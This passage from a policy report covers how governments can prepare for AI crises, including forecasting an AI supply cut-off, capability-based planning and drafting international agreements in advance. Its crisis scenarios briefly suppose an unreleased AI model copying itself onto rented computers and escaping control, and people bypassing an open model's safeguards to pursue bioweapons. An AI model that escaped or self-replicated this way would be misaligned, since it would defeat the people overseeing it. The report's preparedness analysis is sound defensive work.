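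For example, a hospital's planners might estimate a 10% chance of losing access to American AI by the end of 2028. They list three signs that could appear by the end of June 2027. Forecasters then estimate how likely each sign would be if a cut-off were coming and if it weren't. The figures below are hypothetical.

| Sign by June 2027 | Chance if a cut-off is coming | Chance if not | Overall chance of the sign | Chance of a cut-off if the sign appears | Chance of a cut-off if it doesn't |
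|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington requires export licences for frontier models** | 60% | 15% | 19.5% | 31% | 5% |
| **The supplier raises its price by half** | 30% | 25% | 25.5% | 12% | 9% |
| **Washington cuts off another country** | 40% | 5% | 8.5% | 47% | 7% |

The overall chance of the export-licence warning is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.195. A cut-off follows in 0.06 of that 0.195, or 31% of the time. The price rise would probably cause the most complaints in the hospital, but it is nearly useless as a warning because it is almost as likely when no cut-off is coming as when one is.

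The hospital can then decide in advance what to do if a sign appears. In the earlier example, a cut-off cost it €20 million without a fallback and €5 million with one, so a €3 million fallback lasting until the end of 2028 would be worth buying once the chance of a cut-off passed 20%. The hospital would wait for now and buy if Washington introduced export licences, but not if the supplier only raised its price. This works only if the hospital can set up the fallback faster than the crisis develops. The American order of June 2026 took effect without warning, and four in ten cut-offs in the table happen without a licence rule beforehand. The hospital should therefore start early on slow tasks such as training staff.

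A ministry with 20 scenarios and five signs for each could score 100 forecasts within a year or so, even if no crisis occurred. It would learn which of its forecasters to trust, though forecasters who predict the signs well may still misjudge the link between a sign and a cut-off.

Writing the probabilities down also makes the conjunction fallacy easier to catch. In this example, the chance that Washington introduces licences and then cuts the hospital off is 6%, less than the 10% chance of a cut-off for any reason. If officials who had just read a vivid story about export licences put that chain of events at 15%, a colleague could point out that it can't be more likely than a cut-off for any reason.

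## Planning for the capabilities that many crises need

In capability-based planning, a government goes through many crisis scenarios, notes what it would have to do in each, and prepares the abilities that keep recurring. A capability here is something a government can do, such as making a cloud company switch off its computers, and not something an AI model can do. A ministry could instead write a separate emergency plan for each of 20 scenarios, but it would have to staff and rehearse them all, and the next crisis would probably match none of them.

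American defence planners have used capability-based planning since the early 2000s. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied it to AI in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They think experts disagree too widely about AI for anyone to rank its dangers reliably by likelihood. It is easier to work out what a given crisis would require. For example, if an unreleased model copied itself onto rented computers, somebody would have to notice, an agency would have to take charge, and it would need the legal power to have the computers switched off.

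### From scenarios to gaps

The team started with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, the use of AI to concentrate power, biological threats and cyberattacks. They divided each kind by three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intends the harm, whether few or many actors have the dangerous AI, and whether it acts without human approval. This gave eight combinations of answers for each kind of crisis, or 32 in all. The team drew on published sources to find scenarios for these combinations, preferred the more severe one when several fitted, and ended up with just under 30 scenarios.

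The questions are meant to stop one danger from dominating the set of scenarios. When the US Department of Homeland Security drew up a list of target capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of the 15 scenarios it used involved terrorism, which skewed the list. The AI set is also biased, since its four kinds of scenario include neither an economic crisis nor a loss of access to foreign AI.

The team paired actions with targets to describe what a government might have to do. "Contain" paired with "deployment", for example, means cutting off a model that people are already using. Other actions include detecting a problem, restoring a service, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries. The team listed 65 pairs and had time to rate 13. The scenarios show which capabilities matter, but the team took the actions from incident-response guides and earlier proposals.

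For each capability in each scenario, a rater answers five questions:

- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How much would it change the outcome, from one to three?
- How much harm would using it do, from one to three?

If a government would need a capability in a scenario but couldn't improvise it, that capability has to be in place beforehand. The ratings assume an imaginary, generally competent government, so a real government would still have to check which capabilities it already has.

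### What the first ratings suggest

The team judged that 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. They estimated the gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise at 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power. The gap was smaller for biological threats (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing institutions can provide some of what is needed.

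In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable at once. If each worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would work only 28% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of them may in effect have nothing. That conclusion depends partly on the yes-or-no ratings, since in practice a partial success, such as slowing an escaped model by two days, might still save lives.

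The team then tried several rules for deciding which capabilities to prepare first. Mobilising institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under most of them. Such coordination helps in many crises but is seldom decisive. When the team counted only capabilities that could change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while cutting off a deployed model qualified most often, in 32%.

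Coordination may look better than it is because raters had to assume that the capabilities further along the chain were in place. A crisis committee therefore gets credit for orders that nobody may be able to carry out.

The researchers did the ratings themselves, with at most two ratings for each capability, and they don't hold strongly to the ranking. A full exercise would take far more work, since a single rater would have to make 9,100 judgments to answer five questions about each of 65 capabilities in 28 scenarios. Even without one, governments could follow the researchers' main advice with little effort, by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking whether officials have working contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators.

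### A bank run, a court failure and an AI cut-off

The same method works for crises that the team left out. A bank run, a court that can't use its records and a withdrawal of foreign AI all create four of the same needs, though they seem to have little in common.

| | Bank run | Court failure | AI cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect the problem** | Hourly withdrawals | Cases filed and decided, and checks for altered records | A list of which services rely on which model |
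| **Declare an emergency** | An official who can suspend transfers at night | A senior judge who can extend deadlines | A minister who can decide which services come first |
| **Tell the public** | Which deposits are insured | Which hearings will go ahead | Which offices are open and how to apply |
| **Work without the failed system** | Cash and a second payment system | Paper files | Staff who can process claims by hand |
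| **Needed only here** | Emergency lending to banks | Clean copies of judgments | A tested substitute model, and talks with the supplier's government |

The public channel is the easiest of the four to share. During storms in January 2026, the British government sent two emergency alerts to about 500,000 people in Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The government could use the same system to tell people which banks an attack has hit.

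Detection and authority are harder to share across crises. Figures on withdrawals don't show a court's backlog, and in a country with independent courts a minister can't simply take over a judge's powers. The government can still share a duty desk, staffed all night by people who know whom to wake in each case.

Institutions need different skills to work by hand when an AI system fails, but all of them have to be ready to do so for a long time. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, warns that finding out why an AI system failed can take weeks. It wants every system to have a plan for that period before anyone starts using it.

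Counting how many crises need a capability can also mislead. The public channel scores three out of three and emergency lending only one. A government that funded only the high-scoring capabilities could explain to depositors why their bank was failing but couldn't make the emergency loan needed to save it. Planners should therefore also ask, as the team's third question does, whether any single crisis needs a capability that has no good substitute.

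Sharing capabilities across crises creates a risk if crises happen at the same time. Suppose 40 trained officials cover all three crises, and each crisis needs 25. They can handle any one crisis, but not two at once. An AI cut-off could easily cause a second crisis, for example in a court that relies on foreign AI.

It is also unclear who should pay. Suppose a shared channel costs 9 million and would save each of three ministries 4 million. No ministry would buy it alone, although together they would gain 3 million. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the same problem among AI developers, who concentrate on preventing disasters and invest too little in a joint response because the benefits go mostly to others.

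### An American attempt in 2024

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, had already used three scenarios to look for gaps in the US federal government's ability to handle an AI emergency. In one, a company loses control of an AI that has sped up its research tenfold. In another, a foreign power steals a powerful model, probably with an insider's help. In the last, people bypass the safeguards of a freely downloadable model and use it to develop biological weapons.

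They traced a warning's path from the company to the president's advisers and looked for places where it could get lost. An employee might notice a dangerous ability outside a formal safety test, in which case the company had no duty to report it. A government staffer who heard about it might not know whom to tell. A senior official might not see why an AI that does AI research threatens national security, and even one who did might have no plan to follow.

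Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline with trained operators, inspectors inside companies, an AI emergency office and regular drills. They suggested adding AI to the national preparedness system, which already had 32 core capabilities, instead of building a separate system.

This study is easier to act on than a matrix of ratings, because it places each gap at a particular point in a chain. But all three scenarios begin with a frontier AI developer, so most of the recommendations are about finding out what developers know or protecting their models, and would do little to keep a court open. The researchers chose the three scenarios by hand and identified the gaps by reasoning, without testing any of the procedures.

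Progress since then has been slow. The study relied partly on reporting duties in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked NIST, the federal standards institute, to help include AI in incident response standards. Ten months later, in *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still proposing working definitions of an AI incident and planning their first two workstreams. A playbook from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, covers voluntary information sharing.

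California has had reporting duties for AI developers since January 2026, and New York's will apply from January 2027. As in the story of the 24-hour rule, a report helps only if the official who reads it can act. In November 2026, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board and closer coordination between CISA and technology companies, according to *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Proposals in California and Congress for emergency shutdown powers had not become law by 23 November, according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (Bureau of AI).

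IANS's *CISA Moving Quickly to Implement New AI Executive Order* (2026) reports that CISA has lost staff and expertise just as it has been given more to do on AI. RAND's exercises are the closest thing to the drills that the 2024 study recommended, but the government doesn't run them.

### Agreements drafted before the crisis

International preparation is harder still, because the United States and China each put their own advantage first. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding rules may become possible only after an AI crisis. They say governments should draft agreements and build contacts now, because crises tend to activate mechanisms that already exist.

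In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries could act quickly because they already had the staff, expertise and legal powers. During the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in a day, Britain's new cybersecurity centre could coordinate experts through informal contacts. But some hospital trusts shut down their systems because central advice had not reached them in time. In the Covid pandemic, the World Health Organization had no power to enforce a common response, and countries largely improvised their own.

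Chatham House also cites the amendment to phase down HFCs, a group of refrigerant gases, as an example of a draft that was ready. The United States had led work on it years before countries agreed on it in Kigali in 2016. An AI agreement could similarly have fixed obligations and optional parts for different crises. The paper also recommends emergency hotlines between governments, and national crisis powers that start automatically under conditions set in advance, with courts able to check their use.

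Three cases can't show how much preparation contributed, because the crises differed in many other ways. In 2008, for example, every major economy was in trouble and experts broadly understood why. Chatham House itself expects lasting agreements mainly when a crisis hurts all the major powers equally, has a clear cause and falls in a field with trusted experts and existing institutions.

A bank run that spread through several large economies would meet most of these conditions. An AI cut-off would not, because one power would be imposing it. The countries that depend on foreign AI would therefore have to reach an agreement among themselves. A court failure is mostly a domestic matter and needs an emergency law more than a treaty.

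Whoever drafts the rules also gains influence. After the 2008 financial crisis, many poorer countries had to live with rules they had little part in writing. AI companies are already preparing for the laws that might follow a catastrophe, so a government without its own draft may end up working from one the companies wrote.

### Capabilities too vague to fail

A general capability can be defined so vaguely that any government can claim to have it. A ministry with a website, for example, can say it has a trusted public channel. A vague list of capabilities could therefore do more harm than a narrow plan, because officials would wrongly think they were ready.

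Scenarios can supply the missing test, and each one exposes a different weakness in the same capability. In a bank run, the channel might have to reach 80% of a bank's two million customers by 10 p.m. while the bank's app is down. In an AI cut-off, the office that sends the messages might find that it relied on the unavailable model to translate them. If hackers have altered court records, they may have altered the court's website too, so people need a second way to check what it says.

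Britain already combines the two approaches. The Cabinet Office tests 23 response capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios, and in 2026 it had a dedicated team challenge the results for the first time. The UK Government also has a general crisis framework, with a separate plan for each catastrophic risk that sets out who does what. But the assessment is internal, so outsiders can't tell how demanding it was. Mengesha and colleagues also found that nobody was responsible for working out across departments which capabilities AI crises require.

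FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* (2026) points out that an assessment on paper can't establish whether defences and procedures will work together, and recommends exercises with shared criteria. Someone then has to fix the problems the exercises reveal, which mostly didn't happen after Exercise Cygnus.

The test is also too easy if planners reuse the scenarios that helped them choose the capabilities. They should set aside a few scenarios for testing, preferably written by other people. A long power cut would be a good test of the capabilities in the table above, because the alert system that works in all three crises depends on mobile networks, which would start to fail as the masts' batteries ran out.
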